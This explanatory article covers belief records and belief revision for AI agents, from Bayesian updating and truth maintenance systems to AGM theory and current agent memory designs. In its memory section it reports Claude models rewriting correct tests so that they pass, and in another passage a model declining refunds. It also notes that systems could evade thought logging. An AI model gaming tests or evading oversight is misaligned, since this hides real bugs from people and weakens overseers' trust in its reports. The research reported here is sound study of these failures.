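# Belief records for AI agents: tracking what a system believed, why it changed, and which evidence was decisive

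## What is a belief record, and what should it contain?

A belief record is a dated account of what an AI agent or a person held to be true, how confidently, what changed that view, and which evidence was decisive. A doctor's case notes and a forecaster's journal are both close to belief records. In computing, the idea goes back to programs of the 1970s that stored a reason with each conclusion. It matters in practice again now that companies let language models (AI systems that produce text) work as agents, which read messages, search files and take actions such as paying out money. Here, "belief" means a proposition that a system treats as true, to some degree, when it answers or acts, whether or not the system has a mind.

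### A mistaken refund

On 14 May a customer asks a software company for a refund on her subscription. The company refunds unused months only to annual subscribers. Its customer-service agent is a language model with a billing system, a payment tool and a memory of past conversations. The agent believes she is on the annual plan and sends her $84, but she had downgraded to the monthly plan two weeks earlier.

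The company keeps an event log, which is a record of inputs, outputs and actions. An investigator can learn from it that the customer's message arrived at 10:02, that a search of the agent's memory returned a January note with the words "annual plan", that the agent never opened the billing system, and that it called the payment tool at 10:03. But she cannot tell whether the agent relied on the note, took the customer's word, or thought the plan made no difference to refunds, and each of these faults needs a different fix. She also cannot tell whether the agent was nearly certain or guessing.

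A log entry showing that an agent retrieved a fact is weak evidence that the agent believed it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested something close to this. In its hardest tasks, a simulated user settles a fact in one session, such as the amount of a refund, and revises it in a later one. The agent then has to act on the latest value. With a memory that retrieved past sessions by similarity of meaning, the small model gpt-4.1-mini was given the latest value in 55 sessions and acted on it in 30. Old and new values often appeared together with nothing to mark which was newer. The count of 30 may be a little low, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted.

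Current logging standards do not provide for recording an agent's beliefs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, has fields for the model, the conversation, the number of tokens (units of text) and, if the operator opts in, the messages with their tool calls and results. It has no field for a belief, a credence or a reason. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of "events (logs)", from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A refund desk is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even the article's minimum requirements for remote biometric identification cover only the times of use, the reference database, the matching input and the people who verified the result, not what the system believed.

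A belief record is meant to let an investigator answer three questions: what the agent believed and how strongly, what changed that belief, and which evidence was decisive. Evidence is decisive if, without it, the belief would have ended on the other side of a stated threshold. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that users and developers of current agent systems cannot reliably answer questions like these, because no audit trail links a claim to its sources and to the steps that produced it.

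### Credence, log-odds and Bayes' rule

"How strongly" needs a scale. Credence is degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose that 60 percent of the company's customers are on the annual plan, so that the agent starts at a credence of 0.6. It then finds the January note. Suppose also that it would find such a note for 90 percent of the customers who are on the annual plan today and for 10 percent of the rest, mostly people who have changed plan since. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new credence:

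P(annual | note) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

The same update is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A credence of 0.6 has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The note is nine times as likely if she is on the annual plan as if she is not, so it adds ln 9 ≈ 2.197:

0.405 + 2.197 = 2.602, which converts back to a credence of 0.93

On this scale, each piece of evidence has a weight that is added to the total. Suppose the customer also writes that she "paid for the year", and that annual subscribers are twice as likely as others to write this. Her message adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and brings the credence to 0.96. If a wrong refund costs the company nine times as much as a wrong refusal, the agent should pay only above a credence of 0.9, or log-odds of 2.197. Without her message, the total is 2.602, which is still enough for a refund. Without the note,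 it is 1.098, a credence of 0.75, and the agent should refuse, so the note was the decisive evidence. The billing system held much stronger evidence, a downgrade entry that the agent had not read. If such an entry is 200 times as likely for a customer who is off the annual plan as for one who is on it, reading it would have subtracted 5.298 from the total and lowered the credence to about 0.12.

The weights can be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent given her plan. If the customer wrote "paid for the year" because the agent had told her so in April, based on the January note, then the agent is counting the note twice. A record therefore needs provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and how it reached the system. Some models already take provenance into account. When Mishra and Mishra ran their refund tasks on Claude Opus 4.8, it quoted the remembered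 amounts correctly but declined to pay in some cases, saying that the trail "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". This was a single diagnostic run in one domain, and they leave open whether the refusals were prudent or merely obstructive.

With these pieces, a belief record for the refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition | This customer is on the annual plan |
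| Date | 14 May, 10:03 |
| Credence | 0.60 at the start, 0.96 at the time of the refund |
| Revisions | 0.60 to 0.93 on finding the January note; 0.93 to 0.96 on reading the customer's message |
| Provenance | The agent's own note, four months old; the customer's own statement |
| Decisive evidence (threshold 0.9) | The January note |

Li and colleagues propose a similar entry with five fields: the strength of the belief, its uncertainty, its evidence, the reliability of the source, and a score for how open the belief is to manipulation. Recording strength and uncertainty separately is useful because an agent should act differently depending on why it holds a belief at a given strength. It may hold one at 0.6 because it knows only the company average, or because two good documents contradict each other.

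In practice, the credences in a record would mostly be numbers that the model gave when asked, because we shouldn't expect a language model to work through this arithmetic before it pays a refund. Bayes' rule can be used to check those numbers. If the agent reads the downgrade entry and lowers its credence only from 0.96 to 0.90, it has revised far less than the evidence warrants, which is what dogmatism means here.

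### Three things that "belief" can mean

It is unclear whose belief, or which belief, the table describes. For a language model, the word can mean a commitment stored outside the model, such as the January note in the agent's memory. It can also mean a view the model expresses in its output, including a probability it states when asked. Or it can mean a state of the model's internals, either its activations (the numerical signals passing through the network while it works) or its weights (its fixed parameters). Li and colleagues mean stored commitments, and say explicitly that they make no claim about human-like beliefs. A record may be accurate about one kind of belief and wrong about the others.

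A system's stored commitments can fairly easily differ from the views it expresses. For *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers added a passing remark to chats about topics such as garage organising and parking forms, then had five models write their own memory notes. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78 to 100 percent of cases, against at most 5 percent without the remark. But when the models then answered a new question, the remark clearly made only one of them, DeepSeek, omit more of the information the user needed than it did without the remark. An auditor who read the notes would have concluded that all five models held a belief about the user, even though that belief mostly had little effect on their answers.

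A model's stated views can also differ from its internal representations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. The model took on the identity in 98 percent of tests. They then applied a probe, a small classifier that reads a property (here, truth) from the activations, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The training raised the score of the false claims from the figures' own time by only 0.05, and the model stood by those claims 14 percent of the time when challenged. A deeper form of character training moved the score by 0.12, so the gap is not fixed. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may be detecting how likely a statement is to occur in text rather than belief.

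Stated credences are still useful. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected everything the model knew, the decision would add no information about whether the patient was ill. The decisions did add some, so the models knew more than they reported, but only slightly more for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each case, in medicine, a party game of hidden roles, and the forecasting of social-science experiments. They then fitted a single hidden credence per case, assuming that the log-odds of a yes-or-no decision rise linearly with the log-odds of that credence. For highly capable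 models, a credence inferred from one kind of answer ranked the other answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and stated probabilities were among the better measures of the hidden credence. Weaker models did much worse. So for a strong model, the credence in the table is a reasonable guide to what the agent will do, at least in problems with two possible states of the world, the only kind either team tested.

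Even then, the number applies to a particular moment. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's credence changes substantially while it reasons through a single case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals. A record that omits the prompt and the stage of reasoning may therefore be accurate for only one conversation.

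### Chalmers's thought logging

The most ambitious proposal of this sort is thought logging, which the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A thought-logging system would take the facts about another AI system's computation, along with relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of that system's attitudes to propositions, such as its beliefs, credences and goals. In his example, the log for a chess program contains a goal (to win the game), a judgement with credence 0.8 (that moving the queen to f8 will win), a second goal (to make that move), and finally the move. Chalmers is willing to count very simple states as attitudes of a generalised kind, even a thermostat's representation of the temperature, which lets him set aside whether AI systems have minds.

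For a fuller format, Chalmers goes back to *Radical Interpretation* (1974), in which the philosopher David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes and desires. Each entry gives the attitude, its degree, its time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition in a given context. In the refund case, an entry would record that the agent believes, to degree 0.96, at 10:03 on 14 May, what the sentence "she is on the annual plan" expresses in a conversation about this customer. Context in Lewis's sense determines what the sentence means, including who "she" is. For a language model, an entry would also need another kind of context, the prompt under which the model held the belief.

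Lewis wanted to know how physical facts determine the facts about belief. He added that this was not "any real-life task"; nobody has a complete physical description of Karl. Chalmers replies that the task is closer to real life with AI, since a model's developers can inspect nearly all of its computation. They still lack a broad and reliable way to infer its beliefs from that computation, and he expects developing one to take decades.

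Chalmers would extend thought logging in two ways. Reason logging adds links, which are justifications, from earlier attitudes to the later ones they played a substantial part in forming. In the refund case, the links would run from the January note to the belief about the plan, and from that belief to the decision to pay. Mechanism logging also records the internal processes responsible for each attitude. He thinks ordinary readers would gain most from the reasons and scientists from the mechanisms.

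No log of an agent's beliefs can be complete, even in principle. Anyone who believes a proposition p is arguably also disposed to believe "p or q" for every q, so an agent that believes the customer is on the annual plan would also be disposed to believe that she is on the annual plan or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests keeping only occurrent attitudes (those active at the time), keeping only the most significant ones, or letting the reader query the system for attitudes that meet some criterion. The mistaken refund rested on an assumption that nothing had changed since January, which the agent may never have actively considered. If so, a log of occurrent attitudes would miss that assumption, while a query might find it, provided that someone thought to ask.

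### Two hopes and a worry

People want such records so that an auditor, a developer or the customer can see why the agent acted and which source to correct. Li and colleagues also want software to check each revision before it takes effect, and built a prototype that does so. On a benchmark of deceptive material, it cut the share of unsafe responses from 68 to 8 percent. This result concerns filtering and leaves open whether the stored beliefs match anything in the model. Chalmers himself warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade thought logging.

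The other hope is that a belief record will make it easier for its owner, whether an agent or a person, to give up a firm belief after seeing that it rests on one old note. It should also be easier to recognize an error in a written credence of 0.96 than in a vague impression.

Writing a belief down may turn it into a commitment. Li and colleagues describe how an agent can store an early error as an assumption and later mistake it for corroboration, and the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one bad write can contaminate a memory for many later steps. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives examples from programming. After Claude Opus 4.7 repaired ten out-of-date software tests, it left itself a note to fix the test and not the code. It was then given a correct test that had exposed a broken permission check. With the note, it rewrote the test to allow an unknown role to delete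 data, even though it had noticed the bug. Without the note, it kept the failing test and reported the bug. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved similarly on a faulty fraud check. Each of six notes led it to rewrite the correct test, while in all 12 sessions without memory it left the expected values alone. These notes were rules of conduct that the models had drawn too broadly from a handful of cases, with no credence attached. Experiments could test whether a record that also included credences and grounds would have the same effect.

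## How did earlier AI programs keep track of their reasons, and is it rational to do so?

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a truth maintenance system, also known as a reason maintenance system. It worked alongside a second program that did the reasoning. Each time that program drew a conclusion, it sent Doyle's system the reasons for that conclusion. When something changed, Doyle's system worked out which conclusions were still supported.

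### In-lists and out-lists

As Doyle explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), the system keeps a node for each belief, and a node can have any number of justifications. A justification consists of two lists. The in-list names nodes that the system must believe for the justification to hold, and the out-list names nodes that it must not believe. The system labels a node "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" otherwise. "Out" means only that the system does not believe something, which is weaker than believing it false. A justification with two empty lists always holds and makes its node a premise.

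Out-lists allow a program to reason by default, as in "she is on the annual plan unless she has changed it". Here is the mistaken refund as a network of five nodes, before and after the agent reads the downgrade entry in the billing system:

| Node | Condition for being in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note: the January note reads "annual plan" | None (premise) | in | in |
| Downgrade: she has since moved to the monthly plan | No justification at first; a premise once the agent has read the billing entry | out | in |
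| Annual: she is on the annual plan | Note is in and Downgrade is out | in | out |
| Refund: she is due a refund | Annual is in | in | out |
| Subscriber: she is a paying subscriber | Annual is in, or Downgrade is in | in | in |

Annual is an assumption in Doyle's sense, a belief that the system holds partly because some other node is out. When the agent reads the entry, the reasoning program gives Downgrade a justification with two empty lists, and Downgrade comes in. Annual's only justification required Downgrade to be out, so Annual goes out. Refund then loses its only support and goes out too. Subscriber loses one justification but still has the other, so it stays in.

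The program keeps all the old justifications. If the billing entry turns out to belong to another customer with the same name, the program withdraws the justification for Downgrade, and Annual and Refund come back without having to be inferred again.

The refund depended on an unstated assumption that nothing had changed since January. An investigator can read that assumption from the out-list of Annual, but only because the reasoning program supplied it.

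A belief's support also must not be circular. It would be circular if, for example, the agent relied on the customer's word and she was only repeating what the agent had told her. Doyle's system labels both nodes in such a loop "out" unless one of them has support from outside the loop.

Loops through out-lists cause more trouble. If the system should believe A unless it believes B, and B unless it believes A, two labellings are acceptable. If it should believe A unless it believes A, no labelling is acceptable. Doyle designed the system to choose among acceptable labellings by changing as few labels as possible, although it only approximates this because the exact calculation is slow.

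### Tracing a contradiction to its source

So far the agent has learned directly that an assumption was false. More often it learns only that two of its beliefs cannot both be true. Suppose it has not seen the downgrade entry, but the payment tool finds no annual payment from this customer. The agent assumes that the payment records are complete unless there has been an outage, so it concludes that she has made no annual payment. Doyle's system does not represent what its nodes mean, so the reasoning program has to mark "she is on the annual plan" and "she has made no annual payment" as contradictory.

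The system then uses dependency-directed backtracking, which Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had introduced in 1977 for analysing circuits. It follows the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions, which here are that she has not downgraded and that there has been no outage. It then defeats one of them by giving a justification to a node on the relevant out-list. If it chooses the downgrade, it believes that she downgraded, because of the January note and the missing payment, and the beliefs Annual and Refund go out. If it chooses the outage, it believes that the records are incomplete, and she keeps her refund.

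The justifications don't determine which choice is right. The system stores no credences, so it cannot represent that downgrades are much more common than outages. It only narrows the search to the assumptions that could be at fault. If the contradiction follows from premises alone, there are no such assumptions, and the system leaves the contradiction in place.

Recording what each result depends on can save a program a lot of work, as Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, showed with a small puzzle in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). Three unknowns, x, y and z, are each 0 or 1, and each determines a number that takes a long calculation to find. The number from y must differ from the other two. A program that tries all eight combinations from scratch performs 24 long calculations. One that undoes its most recent choice whenever it meets a contradiction performs 14. A program that records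 what each result depended on needs only six, because it doesn't repeat any calculations and doesn't change choices that had nothing to do with the contradiction.

### De Kleer's labels

De Kleer wanted to diagnose faulty circuits. A diagnostic program begins by assuming that each component works, and the measurements of a broken circuit contradict some combination of these assumptions. An engineer wants to compare rival explanations of the fault side by side, but Doyle's system could hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer complained that there was no efficient way to switch to another set or return to an earlier one.

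His own system attaches to each belief a label, which lists the sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. He calls such a set an environment, and he calls a set that leads to a contradiction a nogood. In one of his examples there are five assumptions, A to E, and the program already knows that A, B and E together are a nogood. The belief that x + y = 1 has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}. The belief that x = 1 has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. From these two beliefs the program infers that y = 0. To find the label of the new belief, it merges each environment of the first with each environment of the second:

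{A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D}, {B, C, D, E}

It discards {A, B, D, E}, which contains the nogood. It also discards {A, B, C, D}, because {A, B, C} is enough without D. That leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

To find out whether y = 0 holds under a given set of assumptions, the program now only has to check whether that set contains one of the two environments. It doesn't have to relabel anything, and it can keep inconsistent hypotheses in the same database. An auditor can also use the label to see how much each assumption matters. B and C appear in both environments, so the belief loses its support if either is wrong. If only A is wrong, the belief is still supported as long as D and E hold.

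The drawback is that n assumptions give 2^n possible environments. De Kleer still thought his system practical even for problems with a thousand assumptions. He argued that contradictions usually involve only a few assumptions and so rule out most environments early. He wrote that the system would have to consider every environment only if setting up the problem took about as much work, or if the problem had 2^n solutions.

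Labels can become unmanageable long before that. DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, trace the problem to the merging step, which combines every environment of one belief with every environment of the next. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten beliefs, each of which follows from either of two assumptions of its own. If no combination is contradictory, the conclusion's label contains 2^10 = 1,024 environments, although the programmer entered only 21 justifications. With twenty such beliefs, it contains more than a million. DeCoste and Collins shorten the labels by leaving out any environment that others already cover, given which assumptions imply which. The program must then work out those implications each time someone asks it a question.

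### Revising beliefs without storing reasons

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief revision, now called AGM, that doesn't use justifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it as the dominant theory in its field, and researchers now also test language models against it. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all its logical consequences. The agent can expand the set by adding a sentence, contract it by removing one, or revise it by adding a sentence while keeping the result consistent.

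Logic alone does not determine the result. Suppose that an agent believes that the January note is up to date, and that if the note is up to date the customer is on the annual plan. It learns that she is not on the annual plan. It must give up one of its two beliefs, but either would do. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson therefore wrote down conditions, or postulates, that any reasonable method of revision should meet. The six basic ones are, in plain words:

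- The result again contains everything that follows from it.
- The agent believes the new information afterwards.
- It believes nothing that does not follow from its old beliefs together with the new information.
- If the new information is compatible with its old beliefs, it gives up none of them.
- The result is consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to the same result.

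Two further postulates require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then simply adding q, as long as q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p.

The second condition on the list, that the agent always believes the new information, is strong. A customer-service agent that treated each message as new information in this sense would believe whatever a customer told it last. The theory describes what to do after accepting something, so some other part of the agent has to decide whether to accept it.

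Another difficulty comes from the lack of reasons. Recovery, a disputed postulate for contraction, requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restore the original set of beliefs. Suppose someone believes that George is a German citizen and therefore European. She comes to doubt that he is European, so she also has to give up the belief that he is a German citizen. Then she learns that he is Austrian, and so European after all. By the recovery postulate, she should again believe that he is German. Doyle's system would not draw this conclusion, because nobody gave "he is European" as a reason for "he is German".

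To choose between possible revisions, Gärdenfors uses epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs that determines which to give up last. If "the note is up to date" ranks below "if the note is up to date, she is on the annual plan", the agent gives up the first. This ordering is different from the bias also called belief entrenchment, which is a systematic tendency to revise in favour of the view already held, whatever the evidence. An AGM ordering may sensibly place recent billing entries above old notes. The ordering must respect logic, so if p implies q, then q must rank at least as high as p, because an agent can't give up q and consistently keep p. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that orderings which meet a few such conditions produce the same class of revisions as the AGM postulates.

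### Karen's aptitude test

The AGM theory is a coherence theory, in which a belief may stay as long as it fits with the rest. In a foundations theory, which Doyle's system follows, a belief may stay only as long as there is a satisfactory reason for it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended coherence in *Change in View* (1986) and used the case of a student called Karen to show where the two kinds of theory disagree.

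According to the results of an aptitude test, Karen has a talent for science and music but little for history or philosophy. She is puzzled, because she has had good grades in history and poor ones in music. She concludes that her history course must have been easy and that she did not work hard enough at music, and she decides to take another music course. Some days later she learns that the results were someone else's and that her own have been lost.

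On a foundations theory, she should now give up every belief that rested on the test, including her explanation of the history grade, unless she has other grounds for it. But people often keep a belief after learning that the original evidence for it was worthless, as they did in experiments that Harman drew on. Harman thought they had not kept track of what their beliefs rested on, and so could not tell which ones to give up.

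Harman also thought that people should not try to keep track of their reasons. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman argued that people cannot remember most of their justifications, and that trying to do so would clutter their minds with information they do not need. If they had to give up every belief whose justification they had lost, they would lose most of their beliefs. Harman's rule is that people should give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Under this rule, Karen should drop her belief in her musical talent if she remembers that it came from the test, but she may keep it if she has forgotten where it came from.

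Gärdenfors objected in 1990 that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs," in a passage that Doyle quotes. He added that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most of their beliefs would pass a check of their justifications anyway. He evidently had machines in mind as well as people, since the paper, *The dynamics of belief systems*, describes solutions to such problems as crucial for the use of computers.

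### Do the arguments apply to a machine with cheap storage?

People forget their reasons, but Doyle replies that a system can be useful without reasoning as people do. He adds that people may even prefer a system that reasons differently if they do better with it than on their own.

Harman's argument from clutter depends on the burden of remembering. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, points out that Harman's book repeatedly argues that one of two methods of revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. Such an argument depends on its claim about difficulty, and for a computer the claim about memory is false. Storing three 200-byte justifications for each of a million beliefs would take up 600 megabytes, which is less than many films. The agent can leave the justifications on a disk until it needs them, so they don't get in the way of other thoughts.

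Cheap storage also removes much of the disagreement about Karen. Harman lets her keep the belief in her musical talent only if she no longer knows that it came from the test. A machine in her position could look up the source. It would then positively believe that its reason was no good, and under Harman's rule it should give up the belief. The two theories still differ over beliefs whose sources nobody recorded, but a machine that keeps good records should have few of those.

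Feldman suggests a sensible middle course for these remaining beliefs. He no longer knows how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are generally right and that nobody has corrected him on this one. These facts give him a new justification. If he believes that next Sunday will be sunny but can't recall a forecast, he has no such general reason to trust the belief, and he thinks it is unjustified. An agent could judge its old notes the same way if it kept count of how often notes of each kind turned out to be correct.

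Harman also complained that foundations theories are not conservative, because they require people to give up beliefs that nobody has challenged. Doyle shows how to add conservatism to his system. When the program first adopts a belief, it gives the belief an extra justification, with an empty in-list and "someone has directly challenged this belief" on the out-list. The belief then survives the loss of its original grounds. This is easy to implement, but it would be a poor rule for the refund desk. If the company learned that a faulty import had produced the January note, but nobody directly challenged the belief that the customer was on the annual plan, the agent would go on believing it.

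Gärdenfors's argument about computation is harder to dismiss, because ample storage does not reduce the computation needed. Doyle compares the worst cases. When no justification has an out-list, the time needed to update the beliefs grows at most with the cube of their number, and is typically much less. DeCoste and Collins describe a simple way of finding everything that follows from a set of assumptions in time proportional to the total length of the justifications, which a computer can easily manage for a million beliefs. With out-lists, the worst case is exponential, but so is the worst case for revising by a fixed entrenchment ordering, and the ordering has to change as the agent learns. Doyle argues that if an ordering contained all the information in the justifications, updating it would take roughly as much computation as updating them. He admits that he has no precise analysis of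 this, and he was defending his own system. Still, Gärdenfors gave no figures for the computation either method requires.

How often justifications fail also matters. With the figures assumed for the refund example, about 7 percent of customers with a January note reading "annual plan" are no longer on that plan. Gärdenfors is right that most beliefs of this sort would survive a check, but wrong refunds cost the company so much more than wrong refusals that it has good reason to find the 7 percent that wouldn't.

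Gärdenfors also objected that stored reasons are superfluous because the entrenchment ordering already contains them. On the definition he discusses, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. In his example, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If she stops believing that it is raining, whether she should also give up her belief about the hat depends on how she ranks certain combinations of the two beliefs. That ranking differs according to whether rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, so one can work out from the ordering whether the first belief was a reason for the second.

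Doyle points out that this definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. Someone who gave up either one would still hold the belief, so neither counts as a reason under the definition. The same is true of decisive evidence. If either of two notes would have been enough for the refund, neither was decisive. A list of justifications would contain both notes, which is a good argument for storing the list even when one mainly wants to know what was decisive.

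*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, a later reply to both Gärdenfors and Doyle, proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Someone building a system still has to ask which form is easier to work with. When an agent draws a new conclusion, it can store the step as one new justification, whereas maintaining an ordering would require it to decide where the conclusion ranks among all its other beliefs. Doyle adds that the usual guidelines for ranking beliefs often conflict. For example, a customer's message may be more recent than a billing entry, but the billing entry has more authority. He and Michael Wellman showed that combining these guidelines into one ranking is the same problem as combining voters' preferences, for which Arrow's theorem rules out any method that meets a few reasonable conditions.

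The case for storing reasons is therefore strong for a machine, provided that it has the reasons to store. Doyle could assume this because his reasoning program reported each step as it made it. A language model produces text, so someone or something has to work out which of its stored beliefs depend on which others. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for the memories of language-model agents, but its benchmark takes the links from human-readable annotations and leaves inferring them from the memories themselves to future work. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the justifications from dialogue while seeing only part of the memory.

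*TRACE* (2026) first proposes pairs of statements in which the later may undermine the earlier, then checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a new conversation about train travel should not cancel an existing itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can cancel a recommendation that depended on the old one. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so the method may miss dependencies that nobody stated. It may also create wrong links, which *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns can cause needless revisions as well as missed ones. Gärdenfors's objection therefore still applies in a different form, because the demanding part is now finding and checking the links. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) argues that this effort has to be weighed against the benefit of rechecking old justifications.

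## How do language-model agents store and revise beliefs today?

Most agents that retain information between conversations store it outside the language model, as short pieces of text in a database. When a new task begins, a program searches the database and copies the most relevant entries into the model's prompt. These entries are beliefs in the sense of stored commitments, and some become false as the world changes. The simplest fix is to overwrite an outdated entry with a new one.

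### What overwriting destroys

Suppose the agent reads the billing system on 15 May, the day after the mistaken refund, and replaces "annual plan" with "monthly plan" in its memory. The memory is now correct, but an investigator who opens it in June will find a customer on the monthly plan and an $84 refund the customer was not due, with no record of the belief that led to it. If the agent had instead read another customer's billing entry by mistake, the earlier belief would no longer be there to restore.

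The usual repair is an append-only memory, in which the program adds entries but never alters them. An entry that corrects an earlier one has a link to it. Every entry also has a source and two dates, one for when the thing became true and one for when the agent learned it. The customer's plan then takes up two entries:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | She is on the annual plan | She is on the monthly plan |
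| True from | 8 January | 30 April |
| Learned on | 8 January | 15 May |
| Source | The agent's summary of a chat with her | The billing system |
| Replaces | Nothing | Entry 1 |

From this the investigator can work out that the customer was on the monthly plan when the agent refunded her on 14 May, but that the agent's memory still had her on the annual plan. The investigator needs both dates, because the first alone would suggest that the agent knew about the downgrade and paid anyway, while the second alone would suggest that the customer stayed on the annual plan until 15 May and the refund was correct.

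The two dates also show that the agent's note was true in January and later went out of date, so the company should have the agent recheck old notes before it pays anyone. If the billing system had shown a monthly plan since 8 January, the note would have been wrong from the start, and the company would need to look at how the agent writes its notes.

Some systems already record both when a fact was true and when it was mentioned. One is Zep, which stores an agent's memories as a network of linked facts. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes another, Hindsight, which stores the start and end of the period in which a fact held and, separately, the date someone mentioned it. In Hindsight, a question about April retrieves every fact whose period overlaps with April, regardless of when the agent heard of it.

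### A memory that follows the AGM postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial system that stores each belief as a chain of revisions that cannot be edited, with a movable tag on the current one. In Park's example, an agent has stored that a client prefers warm colours and then learns that the client now prefers cool ones. Kumiho adds a new revision, connects it to the old one with a "Supersedes" link, and moves the tag. Searches leave out the old revision unless someone asks for it. This should help with the problem in Mishra and Mishra's refund tasks, where nothing marked which amount was newer.

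Kumiho also stores links from conclusions to the beliefs they depend on, much like Doyle's justifications. After a belief changes, a program can follow these links to list the conclusions that may need review. Park contrasts this with Letta, a memory system that keeps an agent's notes as files under Git, a version-control tool. Git also preserves old versions, but it does not show which other files depend on a changed file.

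Park proves that Kumiho's operations satisfy five of the six basic AGM postulates for rational revision. The exception is the requirement that a set of beliefs contain all its logical consequences, which a database of explicit statements could not meet. Park also rejects recovery, the disputed postulate illustrated by the case of George the supposed German, and leaves open whether the operations satisfy the two further postulates. The proofs cover only a very simple logic, in which each belief is a bare statement such as "client, prefers, cool colours".

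Kumiho behaved as the postulates require in all 49 automated test scenarios. It also scored 93 percent on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark that tests whether an agent remembers a relevant constraint when the question gives little hint of it. When the benchmark's creators repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s, still far above the 46 percent of the best published alternative.

The 49 scenarios confirm only that the code does what the design specifies. A language model still writes the summaries that go into the graph, and the postulates don't prevent it from recording something the client never said. Park's statement that the graph "contains no fabricated information" is therefore too strong. The postulates also don't rank sources, so another mechanism has to stop a customer's message from replacing a billing entry.

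### What the surveys find missing

An agent can rank its sources only if it knows what they are. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, lists what a program should store with each memory entry: the type of source, the time, which agent wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, how the program transformed that evidence, the confidence, and the history of updates. It also recommends that memories distinguish raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. The words "annual plan" in the January note could have come from the customer, from the billing system, or from the agent's guess based on the size of her last payment. These sources deserve different degrees of trust, but the note doesn't record which one the agent used.

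Wang and colleagues also separate what influenced an action from what supported it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. In their scheme, if a program can trace content from a source to a claim but has no record that the source supports the claim, it marks the link only as a "candidate".

Existing memory systems fall well short of this. Wang and colleagues rated seven of them and found that all at least partly supported recording writes and retrievals, but none fully handled conflicts between entries or fully checked entries against their evidence. They also found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action, and few reports of systems protecting their records against tampering. The seven systems do not include Kumiho or Hindsight, and nobody outside the team checked the ratings. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026),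 which covers 435 works, reaches a similar conclusion. Researchers have concentrated on storing and retrieving information, and much less on governing it or recovering from errors. The rarest ability is rollback, which means undoing a bad entry and everything that followed from it.

If the agent's memory is append-only, the company cannot delete the customer's data when she asks. Ding and colleagues point out that even a deleted record can survive in a summary the agent derived from it. A program could find those summaries by following the same links that let an investigator trace a belief back to its source, so a company that wants to delete data thoroughly has a reason to keep good provenance records.

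Even a complete and well-labelled memory may not show what the agent acted on. *Operative Contexts* separates stored memory from the "operative context", the information that guides behaviour. An agent may hold both plan entries, with the right dates and links, and still act on the old one without the customer finding out. The paper proposes stress tests for this kind of failure, such as checking whether an agent tells the user about a conflict before it acts.

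### How well models revise without help

Once the agent has read the downgrade entry, it should drop the beliefs that she is on the annual plan and that she is due a refund, and keep everything else. *AGM-Bench* tests whether seven language models can do this, using 2,400 artificial reasoning problems derived from the AGM postulates. Each problem gives a model some premises and then new information that may contradict them.

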